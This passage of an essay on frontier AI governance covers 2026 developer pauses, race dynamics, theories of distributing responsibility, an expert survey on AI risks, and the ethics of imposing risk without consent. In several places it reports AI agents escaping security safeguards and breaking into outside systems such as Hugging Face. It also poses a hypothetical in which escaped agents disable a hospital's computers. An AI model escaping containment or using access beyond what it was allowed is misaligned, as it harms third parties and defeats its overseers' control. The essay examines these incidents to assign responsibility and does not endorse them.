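The difference does affect what we can reasonably demand of a developer, however. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer may have no duty to stop indefinitely on its own if this would only hand the lead to someone more reckless. But it should then support rules that would bind everyone, and not lobby against them. In an assurance game, it can do more by itself, so it should say exactly when it would pause and let outsiders check whether it has. A developer that keeps its plans secret and then says it cannot trust its rivals to pause is partly responsible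 for their distrust of it.

### Who paused in 2026

In July, AI company staff signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately (Fortune, 2026). It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. It did not ask anyone to pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

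Two companies nevertheless held something back during the year without waiting for those tools.

| When (2026) | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Its Mythos model | About four months |
| Summer | OpenAI | Part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Open-ended when announced |
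| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better |

By the companies' own accounts, these pauses weakened their competitive position. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos. OpenAI paused in September after one of its models got around security safeguards and reached the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

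On 30 November, Amodei announced the six-week delay to pretraining. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when rivals are so close. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to areas such as security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the lost time.

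Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The blogger accepts that something probably did move, because the company's share sale documents had mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But a rival that cannot check the dates has little reason to rely on them. Embedded evaluators could solve this if Anthropic let them confirm when training starts.

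Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, scathingly compared Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. If six more generations of models remained before AI reached the level he fears, the waits would add only 12 weeks in total.

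Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Over six generations, that would add about 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time he said in September could greatly reduce the risk. The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days roughly indicates how much more delay Anthropic would accept if its rivals had to do the same.

### Whether rivals followed

Soon after Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, Altman said that OpenAI would have them too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* also reports that Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, endorsed Amodei's call. But Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could choose not to release what they developed.

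There is much less evidence that one company's pause led another to pause. OpenAI's pauses followed its own security incidents, and Anthropic presented its delay as its own precaution. Google seems to have kept up its pace. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Release dates are weak evidence about Google's training, because a company may finish a model months before releasing it. Anthropic also released models that autumn, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay.

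On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI also called for shared standards so that companies that spend longer on safety don't lose out to faster ones. The two leading developers were therefore both asking for rules that would slow them both down.

### Which game they are playing

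Those requests do not show which game the companies are in, because a company would ask for a joint slowdown in either one. In an assurance game, it would ask because it sincerely wants a joint slowdown. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would ask because it prefers a joint slowdown to a race, even if it would cheat given the chance.

The agreement on evaluators is better evidence of an assurance game. A company that planned to break its promises would not want outsiders with employee-like access watching. If OpenAI and Anthropic give evaluators that access and let them report what they find, each will have more reason to believe the other's promises.

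The pauses themselves prove less, because protecting a model from theft is in Anthropic's own interest, and OpenAI had good reasons to stop runs that might break into somebody else's computers, whatever its rivals did. But the pauses undermine the claim that no company can afford to slow down alone. Anthropic gave up part of its lead by holding back Mythos and still raised a great deal of money from investors in November. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning it announced the training delay, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

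None of this shows that either company would accept a long halt, even a joint one. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and Altman has said that pacing does not mean stopping. The two companies may therefore be in an assurance game over delays of a few weeks or months and in a prisoner's dilemma over longer ones, because a longer delay would let a company that continued alone gain a larger lead, which makes continuing more tempting.

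More developers also make agreement harder. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might slow down along with several other developers, but that some might refuse. If one strong competitor would continue regardless, promises between OpenAI and Anthropic would not be enough, and somebody would have to enforce a limit on that competitor. Chinese developers are the usual example. But Amodei estimates that American models are sometimes six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which would leave room for a short joint slowdown without giving up the lead.

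The evidence from 2026 therefore supports the replaceability argument only as a reason for a developer not to stop alone for long. The argument does not excuse a developer that refuses to delay briefly or to let outsiders verify the delay. Altman seems to agree. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes him as writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He added that companies need not wait for a new law or an exemption from competition law to act.

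The argument that a rival would have done the same does not help excuse the July break-in. Competition may explain why OpenAI hurried to restart its tests, but there is no sign that a rival's agents would have broken into Hugging Face that week if OpenAI had kept its own agents switched off.

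## What makes someone responsible: cause, ability, benefit or role

Even if OpenAI has no excuse for the July break-in, people still have to decide who should prevent the next one. OpenAI caused the last one, the American government could order every developer to take precautions, cloud companies earn money from the tests they host, and a hospital has to protect its patients whoever the attacker is. Each of these facts is a reason to give the job to a different party.

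In *Distributing responsibilities* (2001), the political philosopher David Miller asked how to choose between such reasons. He called a duty to put a bad situation right *remedial responsibility*, which is a form of forward-looking responsibility. According to a colleague's talk published by the University of Oxford (2010), the article begins with the sanctions on Iraq. People agreed that Iraqis were suffering but disagreed about whether Saddam Hussein's government or the countries behind the sanctions had to help them.

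Miller (2008) warned in *Global Justice and Climate Change* that if "human beings collectively" have a duty to stop global warming, no particular person or group has one, and each can pass the job to somebody else. The claim that society must make AI safe has the same problem.

### Five grounds for a duty

The most familiar ground for responsibility is having *caused* the danger. Miller thinks the polluter-pays rule is sound in itself, because it deters pollution and people should answer for their effects on the world. The rule fits climate change badly because many of the people who emitted the gases are dead, but it fits AI better because almost everyone who built today's frontier models is alive. The duty to pay need not involve fault. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, argues that people can be responsible for the bad outcome of a risk they were right to take. So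 a developer that tested a model carefully might still owe something to a hospital that the model damaged.

*Ability* is a better ground in an emergency. If a child is drowning, the strongest swimmer on the beach should usually go in, even if she did nothing to cause the danger. But a rule based only on ability can be unfair to people who prepare. If only one developer hires an excellent security team, its rivals could save money by leaving every emergency to that team.

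Those who *benefit* from a danger may also owe something, because it seems unfair to keep the gains while others bear the risk. But this reason is weaker than it looks. For example, a company that repairs hacked computers earns more after break-ins, but few people would say it owes the victims its profits.

An *office* assigns a duty in advance. A lifeguard has to rescue a drowning child even if a better swimmer is nearby, so no time is lost deciding who should act. Miller does not list office as a separate ground, but it matters a great deal for governments. However, somebody has to create the office first. In July 2026, for example, no public body had the job of checking models that OpenAI ran only internally.

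Finally, people have duties because of their *ties* to others. *Moral Entanglement*, an article on responsibility for what others do, gives the example that we expect something of a criminal's parents even if they did nothing to encourage the crime. Ties also explain why Australians look to their own government for protection. But ties are a poor guide to who should help when the people at risk are strangers to everyone who could.

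### How Miller combines them

Miller proposes the *connection theory*, in which people look for every connection between those in need and those who might help. If only one party has a connection, that party has the duty to help. If several do, people have to weigh the connections against each other.

Collins, in *Distributing States' Duties*, adapts an example from Miller in which a mountaineer is hurt and needs help getting down. If the injury is serious, the strongest member of the team should go with him in case he needs carrying. If it is slight, his closest friend might be the better choice. If somebody caused the injury, that person may owe him the help. These grounds can also add up. Suppose the person who caused it is his sister, but she slipped on wet rock, they have not spoken for years, and she is only a little stronger than the others. Her part in the accident, her relationship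 to him and her strength are each weak grounds, but together they may be enough to give her the duty.

People applying the theory have to decide for themselves how much each ground should count. In *Collective Remedial Responsibility and Historical Injustice*, Dzah (2017) reads Miller as weighing them all equally and argues that ability should come first. If a state that committed an injustice cannot afford to repair it, Dzah would pass the duty to states that can. The mountaineer case is a good reason to reject both equal weighting and putting ability first in every case.

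Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, raises the opposite objection, that Miller's theory could let states that caused suffering escape the duty to remedy it. A reckless AI developer might similarly leave a rich government to repair the damage. An example from Collins suggests an answer. Five teenagers are moving a bookcase when one of them, Tim, stops watching his step and drops it on a child's foot. All five should lift the bookcase as hard as they can, but Tim should pay the medical bill if the group's duty comes only from his carelessness. In the same way, a government can deal with an emergency first and charge the developer afterward. Brooks would point out that no international body can enforce the duty to help or the duty to pay.

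Collins then proposes a way to divide the cost when a group's duty has more than one ground. The group first splits the cost between the grounds according to their weight, then splits each part between members according to how far that ground applies to them. Suppose three developers set up a joint body that owes a hospital $90 million for damage done by developer A's agents. If cause counts twice as much as ability, the group divides $60 million according to who caused the damage and $30 million according to who can pay. A holds one-sixth of the three companies' wealth, B half and C a third.

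| Developer | Share for cause | Share for ability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 million | $5 million | $65 million |
| B | $0 | $15 million | $15 million |
| C | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |

If A went bankrupt and left the joint body, no remaining member would have caused the damage, and the body would be $60 million short. Collins faces the same problem when a state owes compensation for a wrong that all its present citizens are too young to have committed. She would divide the shortfall on other grounds, if those grounds also give the group a reason to act. For example, B and C might have to pay more because they profit from the same kind of tests.

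Neither Miller nor Collins offers a formula for weighting the grounds of responsibility, such as whether cause should count twice as much as ability. The arithmetic is easy once someone has chosen the weights, but most real disputes will be about which weights to choose.

### Five parties and one dangerous test

Suppose a developer in California is about to restart a test although its staff have warned that the agents might escape. Escaped agents could disable the computers of a hospital in Melbourne that is one of the developer's customers. The table ranks five parties on each ground, with 1 for the strongest reason to act. Some of the rankings are debatable.

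| Party | Cause | Ability | Benefit | Office | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Cloud company hosting the test | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| American government | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Australian government | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Hospital | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The developer ranks first on cause and ability because it is running the test and can call it off. The cloud company ranks first on benefit, since the developer must pay it even if the model fails. The American government is the only public authority that can give the developer orders. The hospital has the closest ties to the patients.

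If the grounds count equally, a crude method is to add up each party's ranks, with the lowest total marking the strongest duty. The developer comes first with 11, followed by the American government with 13, the cloud company with 16, the hospital with 17 and the Australian government with 18. If office counts double, the American government moves ahead with 14, and the developer has 15. Adding ranks ignores how far apart the parties are on each ground. The developer can cancel the test, while the hospital can do almost nothing about it, and that gap is much larger than any difference between the developer's profits and the cloud company's.

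The ranking also depends on the task. If the task is to slow down the whole industry, the American government can do more than any developer. Once the agents are inside the hospital's network, the hospital is probably the only party that can disconnect its machines in time. The question of who is responsible for AI is therefore too broad to have one answer, but it is fairly clear that the developer should call off this test. The other parties also have duties, which don't replace the developer's or each other's. The American government should have rules that require the developer to call off the test, the cloud company should ask what it is hosting, and the hospital should be able to work without its computers.

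Each party will prefer the ground for responsibility that suits it. Miller describes the same habit in climate negotiations, where countries choose whichever principle of fairness burdens them least. When Jensen Huang defended Nvidia to the senators who asked him about chip smuggling, he argued about cause and ability. Nvidia would have a much weaker case on benefit. Miller still thinks arguing about principles helps, because no country can propose to do nothing while everyone else acts and expect others to find that fair.

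### What 272 experts thought

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in 37 countries who should deal with the risks of AI. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. The study covered 24 risks, ranging from discrimination and scams to weapons and AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated responsibility only for the risks they said they knew about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people.

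For each risk, the experts scored seven kinds of party from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose models received median scores of 4 to 5 for nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, which Saeri and colleagues group together, received 4 to 5 for most. People indirectly affected by AI received 2 to 3 for most risks. Suppliers of computing power and data scored comparatively low.

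The experts gave almost the reverse answer about who is most *vulnerable*. They rated users and people whom AI affects indirectly at 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks. Developers mostly scored 3 to 4, because they may face lawsuits, new rules and damage to their reputation. Infrastructure suppliers scored only 2 for most risks. Saeri and colleagues point out that this is normal in other industries, since a badly made aircraft endangers its passengers more than its engineers. Aviation has strict standards, enforcement and liability to make engineers careful, but AI has little of this so far.

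The experts also estimated the chance that each risk would lead to a catastrophe within five years, both if companies and governments take no new measures and if they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
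| Races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With them, five remained above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. No risk fell below 5%.

In these numbers, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is far less terrible. The percentages can't be added together, because one disaster could count under several headings. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than people with a proven forecasting record. Still, if the experts are even roughly right that ordinary measures would remove almost half of the risk from dangerous capabilities, then governments and developers have a strong duty to act, based on their ability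 to reduce that risk. The survey did not specify what those measures would be or who would have to take them.

### How far to trust the panel

Saeri and colleagues recruited people from their own database of experts, through those experts' colleagues, through professional networks, and through a public self-nomination form. In the first two routes, which they could track, 163 of the 826 people invited took part. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than those who ignore it. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, and 68% were men.

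Only 4% of the panel worked for frontier AI companies and about 5% for governments, so the panel mostly assigned responsibility to other people. Few members had a personal reason to protect developers or officials, but most could not say from experience what a developer or regulator is able to do.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study. It reviewed the design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, did not influence the data, analysis or reporting. Two of the many co-authors work for the bank. Nothing in the paper suggests that the bank influenced the result, although a bank that uses AI would welcome the conclusion that developers and governments should do most of the work. Most experts would probably have given developers a high score whoever funded the study.

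A more serious problem is how the survey defined responsibility. The experts had to combine three things into one score: *obligation* (how far a party should take the lead), *capability* (whether it has the skills and resources) and *causal influence* (how much it contributes to the harm). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* rightly treats having an obligation and having caused something as different matters. Suppose one expert would give a cloud company 1 for causal influence, 5 for capability and 3 for obligation, and another would give it 3 for each. Both might answer 3 overall. The survey would then record perfect agreement, although the first expert thinks the company is highly capable but contributes little to the harm, and the second thinks it is moderate on all three measures.

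Obligation also differs in kind from capability and causal influence, which are grounds for a duty rather than the duty itself. An expert who decides that developers are capable, and concludes from this that they are obliged to act, may count the same fact twice.

The experts' comments are more informative than their scores because they show each expert's grounds for assigning responsibility. One appealed to cause, holding developers responsible because they design the models. Another appealed to role, and thought governments had even more responsibility than companies because it "ultimately falls on them to protect the public". A third appealed to ability, and wanted to spare the people affected by AI because they "lack both the agency and systemic leverage" to reduce the risks. These three experts could agree on all the scores and still disagree about a case in which cause, role and ability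 point to different parties.

Some experts disagreed. One compared AI to a knife and argued that manufacturers would make only blunt knives if the law held them more responsible than users. Another defended a high score for infrastructure suppliers, arguing that developers often switch on a cloud company's tool for detecting bias and trust it to work. The survey also put suppliers of data and suppliers of computing power in the same category, though their roles are quite different.

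The definition did not include profit. That may help explain why infrastructure suppliers scored so low, since the strongest reason a cloud company or chip maker has a duty is that it benefits from AI.

### What other people think

Both the Delphi panel and the participants in Taiwan's deliberation could name several parties as primarily responsible. Neither group had to decide who should act if each party waited for the others.

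In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and about as many doubted that the government would regulate it effectively. The survey measured trust, and people can hold a company responsible without trusting it. But the results suggest that many people expect companies and the government, the two parties that the experts rated highest, to neglect their duty.

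Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, studied how people reach their views. They interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They identified four difficulties: working out who is responsible for AI's effects on society, keeping up with the news, explaining AI to colleagues and relatives, and choosing between competing priorities.

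Anthis and colleagues think people cope by using *frames*, familiar ways of making sense of something new. Some see AI as an ordinary tool, for example, and others as more like a human coworker. The frame could easily affect whom they hold responsible. Someone who thinks of a model as a tool will probably look for whoever made it badly or misused it, as Delangue did when he compared OpenAI's agents to a dishwasher. Someone who thinks of it as a coworker may blame the model, and Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research in which users readily attributed responsibility to AI systems. The Delphi panel could not blame the model, because the seven parties on its list were all people or organisations.

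Anthis and colleagues interviewed people who worked in AI, and did so before agents had broken into Hugging Face or the Medicare portal. A patient whose hospital had lost its records to an escaped agent might find it much easier to say who is responsible.

### Why opinion does not settle the matter

Expert agreement is evidence that a view may be right, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the experts know. If nine out of ten experts thought that patients were responsible for finding mistakes in AI summaries of their records, they would be wrong, because many patients do not know that the summaries exist. A cybersecurity specialist can judge whether a cloud company is able to detect a dangerous test, but has no similar expertise on whether a company that profits from a risk owes more than one that does not. Saeri and colleagues accept part of this point when they describe disagreement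 about responsibility as largely a matter of values, which more data would not resolve.

One could object that opinion does make people responsible, at least in law. Duff argues in *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?* that being responsible means being held responsible by somebody within a social practice. For example, a court can hold a defendant responsible for a crime, but people in a society without courts or similar institutions would not be responsible in that way. Tronto's idea that democracies allocate care is similar, since people can give someone a duty by agreeing on who will do what.

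That is a good account of offices, but it does not make a survey's results binding. The 272 experts had no authority over OpenAI, and OpenAI did not owe them an explanation. A legislature does have such authority. If Congress gave a regulator the job of approving every restart after a security alert, the regulator would have a duty it does not have today, even if all the experts had thought someone else should do it.

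## Whether a few may put everyone at risk without asking them

A regulator that approves restarts would have to decide how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it. The Truthdig opinion piece *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* objects that AI companies are deploying dangerous technologies "without the consent of the people". Nobody asked the nurse in Melbourne for her consent. But drivers who pass her house also put her at risk without asking, and most people think driving is permissible.

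### Why everyone cannot have a veto

Many philosophers think people have a right not to be harmed and also a right not to be put at risk by others. Smith (2024) notes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that trying to spell out this second right raises notorious puzzles. The main one concerns consent. Hansson (2004) explains in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that if everyone at risk had to agree, the result would be a "society of stalemates", in which any pedestrian could forbid the whole town to drive and any driver could forbid the pedestrian to heat her house with coal.

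A rule that ignored very small risks would avoid this, but it is hard to say where the cut-off should be. Hansson draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick's observation that people who believe in strong property rights think stealing even a penny violates them. If no harm is too small to count, it is unclear why some probabilities should be too small to count. Asking what people *would* agree to does not help much, because some people are cautious and others like to gamble, and nobody has shown which rule they would all accept.

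Hansson therefore starts from a presumption that nobody may put another person at risk, and looks for the conditions that override it. He first considers allowing a risk only if the person who bears it gains more than she risks. That would still ban most driving, since she gains nothing from strangers' journeys. But she does gain from a system in which everyone may drive, including her. She may also gain from a wider exchange of risks, living near a factory whose products she never buys while using products from a factory near someone else. Hansson also requires the system to be fair, because a society could expose its poorest workers to most of the danger and still leave them slightly better off than they would be alone. In his final version, a person may be put at risk only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

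Frontier AI does not clearly meet this condition. The nurse may benefit from better medicines, but she has no comparable power to endanger OpenAI's investors, and their financial gains are far larger than hers. A developer could reply that a cure for cancer would be worth more to her than any number of shares. The developer would then have to show that she is likely to get the cure at a price she or her government can pay.

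### What expected benefit permits

Suppose releasing a model has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive. That is 80 million expected deaths, roughly as many as the Second World War caused. People who judge risks by expected benefit would allow the release if it did enough good to outweigh this, for example by saving 100 million lives that nothing else could save. They would care about consent only if asking for it changed the result.

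Hansson thinks this approach works best for frequent, small accidents. If compulsory seat belts cut expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, the government can be fairly sure that about 100 more people will survive each year, because chance evens out over so many accidents. That cannot happen with a single event that kills everybody. In this example, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everybody does, so 80 million is not a forecast of how many people will die. The number still shows how serious a 1% risk is, but a developer cannot defend such gambles by their average result over many attempts, because a single loss would leave nobody alive to make another.

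His other objection concerns fairness. In one example, gas is leaking in a factory, and the only competent repairman has a 90% chance of dying if he goes in. Releasing the gas instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means ten, but Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him. Unlike an extinction risk, smaller AI accidents also single people out, since a test that goes wrong may harm one hospital's patients while the benefits go to customers elsewhere.

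### What the British safety regulator would tolerate

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives limits for industrial risks. It treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for workers, or one in 10,000 for members of the public, as normally intolerable, and a yearly risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, people may tolerate a risk for the sake of its benefits, as long as the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.

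The table converts some chances of killing everyone into each person's yearly risk. The last row uses the lower end of Evan Hubinger's estimate.

| Chance of killing everyone | Each person's yearly risk | Compared with the limit for the public |
|---|---|---|
| 1% within one year | 1 in 100 | 100 times the limit |
| 1% spread over ten years | About 1 in 1,000 | About ten times |
| 1% spread over a century | About 1 in 10,000 | About the same |
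| 10% spread over ten years | About 1 in 100 | About 100 times |

HSE can draw on records of how often valves and tanks fail, but the chance that AI kills everyone is a matter of judgement, and informed people disagree about it enormously. The table also leaves out any lives AI might save. And a limit on each person's risk is the same whether an accident would kill one person or the whole species, so it doesn't account for everyone dying together or for the generations who would never be born.

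HSE has a separate test for large accidents, under which a risk of killing 50 or more people in one accident is intolerable if it exceeds one in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, extends this test for sites with major chemical hazards by reducing the tolerable frequency in proportion as the number of deaths rises. At eight billion deaths, the limit would be about one in 800 billion a year. Nobody designed the rule for such a case, and no developer could prove that it met that limit.

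The regulator's method is more useful for AI than its numbers. HSE's inspectors expect an operator to answer two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The operator must adopt any reasonable measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In 2008, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million. At that value, cutting the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.99% would be worth about £1.3 trillion, because it would prevent 800,000 expected deaths. Nobody can say which precaution would achieve that, so a developer cannot use this calculation to decide how much to spend. But OpenAI could still have asked why it left the monitoring software out of the July tests.

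### What each person could reasonably reject

*Contractualists*, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, think an action is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Each objection must be made on behalf of a single person. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) gives the example of killing a man called Bob to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Bob's objection is stronger than any one of theirs, and they may not combine their objections.

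Contractualists disagree about how to treat risks. Endörfer describes ten million people who live under a flight path and never fly. Each has a one in a million chance over a lifetime of being badly injured by falling debris, so about ten will probably be hurt. *Ex ante* contractualists consider each person's position beforehand. A one in a million risk is a small burden, so they would allow flying. *Ex post* contractualists consider the position of whoever turns out to be injured. Somebody almost certainly will be, and losing an arm is far worse than missing a holiday, so it seems they would have to ban flying.

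An *ex post* contractualist's verdict on an AI model can depend on how its risk is spread. One model might give each of eight billion people an independent 1% chance of dying, while another might have a 1% chance of killing everybody at once. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, and so is the expected number of deaths, 80 million. An *ex post* contractualist would reject the first model because it is practically certain to kill someone. But the second will probably kill nobody, and Endörfer accepts that even *ex post* contractualists might discount such unlikely harms. They could therefore be more lenient about the second model, which seems backwards because that model might end the human species.

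The ban on adding up objections has another awkward result. Suppose a patient has a 5% chance of being saved by a cure the model would discover, while everyone else faces a 1% chance of death from the same model. The patient's claim is stronger than any other individual's, so *ex ante* contractualists might have to permit the release even if she were the only person it could help. They could avoid this by giving more weight to how people treat one another. Rahul Kumar, whom Endörfer quotes, thinks a person can object to a type of conduct apart from its consequences. For instance, someone might object that a company gambled with her life without giving her a say.

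Kumar defends air travel on the conditions that airlines take proper care and that anyone who is hurt has a claim to compensation. Endörfer doubts that *ex ante* contractualists can justify full compensation. If a farmer's risk of being hit by falling plane debris counted for almost nothing beforehand, their view seems to imply that he is owed almost nothing after it takes off his arm, which Endörfer considers callous. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so a developer who wanted to justify that risk in Kumar's way would have to rely entirely on having taken proper care.

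### Why a good decision can still dominate people

In political philosophy, *republicans* think people are unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power over them. Their usual example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The slave is still not free, because the master could change his mind. Republicans call this *domination*, even if the master never interferes.

In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) apply this idea to risk. In 2018, some residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his mother complained, "They didn’t ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." The boy was unharmed, but Maheshwari and Nyholm think the family was wronged because the company had far more power than the residents, whose safety depended on decisions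 they could not control. Maheshwari and Nyholm add that companies had moved their tests to Arizona to avoid stricter rules in states such as California.

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) propose finding such relationships by asking, for any risk from AI, who decides, who benefits and who is exposed. From the philosopher Jonathan Wolff, they take four arrangements in which some people depend on others.

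| Arrangement | Who decides | Who benefits | Who is exposed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalist | A | B | B | A developer designs a model that a patient's treatment depends on |
| Guarantor | A | B | A | Microsoft promises to pay users' legal costs if its AI tools infringe copyright |
| Negative externality | A | A | B | OpenAI tests its agents and they break into Hugging Face |
| Adjudicatory | A | B | C | A regulator lets a company run robotaxis among pedestrians |

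A possible catastrophe does not fit neatly into any row. Anthropic's executives make the decisions and benefit from them, but they and their families would die along with everyone else. That gives them a strong reason to be careful, which a factory owner who lives far from his own pollution may lack. It does not give anyone else control. A pilot who takes off in a storm also shares the danger with the passengers, but they chose to board, and most people have made no similar choice about AI.

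Douglas and colleagues argue that the decision-maker's responsibilities can stop dependence from turning into domination. A robotaxi company has to answer to its passengers, who chose to ride, but pedestrians made no such choice and have little protection from the company's decisions beyond traffic laws. A responsibility limits a company's power only if somebody outside the company can enforce it. Anthropic was free to drop its promise to pause, and republican political theorists worry about that kind of unchecked power. Wiser executives would not satisfy them, because people would still depend on the executives' goodwill.

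Maheshwari and Nyholm go further and say that imposing a risk is probably wrong, whatever the benefits, if it establishes domination. That seems too strong if an unchecked company has the only treatment for a plague. Domination is a good reason to change who controls a decision, but it does not show what the decision should be, since a public with full control over AI could still choose to build something reckless.

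### Where people can say no

People do have some control over data centres, because they need land, electricity and often water. In 2025, a developer proposed Project Blue, a $3.6 billion data centre on 290 acres outside Tucson, Arizona. The county agreed to sell the land, but the plan depended on Tucson annexing the site and supplying it with water. Residents packed public meetings to object, and in August the city council voted unanimously against the plan. The developer then switched to a design that used less water and continued outside the city limits. State regulators approved the project's electricity supply agreement that December.

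So Tucson's residents could refuse to supply the water, but they could not stop the project. The formal questions before the council also concerned local matters such as water and power. Nobody at a planning meeting can decide whether the models in the building will be safe, and a developer that is turned away may train the same model in another state.

Grid operators have a different kind of control. A 2025 Texas law requires the largest new users of electricity, including data centres, to be able to cut their consumption in a grid emergency, so that other customers keep their supply. An operator that used this control could interrupt a training run, but it would have no authority to consider what the model might do.

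An American company needs no permit to start training a frontier model. In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set threshold of computing power, but it does not have to wait for approval. Tucson residents therefore have more formal say over a data centre's water pipe than over a model that its developers think might kill them.

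### Experiments in giving the public a say

AI companies have consulted the public several times, but rarely on anything that would slow them down. Landemore describes many of these exercises in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She is a political theorist who campaigns for citizens' assemblies and advised OpenAI on one of its projects. In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI model, then trained a test version on the results. The test version was less biased than the standard model in some areas. OpenAI funded ten teams that year to develop ways of collecting public views, but Landemore says the effort never amounted to anything close to what the company could have supported.

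The later exercises have had little visible effect. Meta held online forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries, on subjects such as how chatbots should treat different cultures. Landemore cites no product that Meta changed as a result. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped it would do for them. All of them used Anthropic's own model, Claude, so the interviews left out people who avoid AI. A small internal team wrote the new principles for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026, with advice from a few outside experts and from Claude itself.

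Governments have also tried consulting the public. In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, 60 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing AI and gave their recommendations to officials. Random selection avoids Anthropic's problem of hearing only from customers. But negotiators had already agreed on the main terms of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, so the panel came too late to influence them. Taiwan's deliberation in March 2024 was better timed, because the government was still drafting its law on fraud.

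Landemore wants a much larger process, in which AI companies would first use their own chatbots to consult people around the world. This could produce a draft set of principles within months. People would then debate the draft online with one another, and national assemblies would feed into a global one that could confirm or replace the draft. She acknowledges that the models are not neutral. An investigation by *The Economist* compared 25 of them with surveys in 88 countries and found that their values were often more extreme than the average person's.

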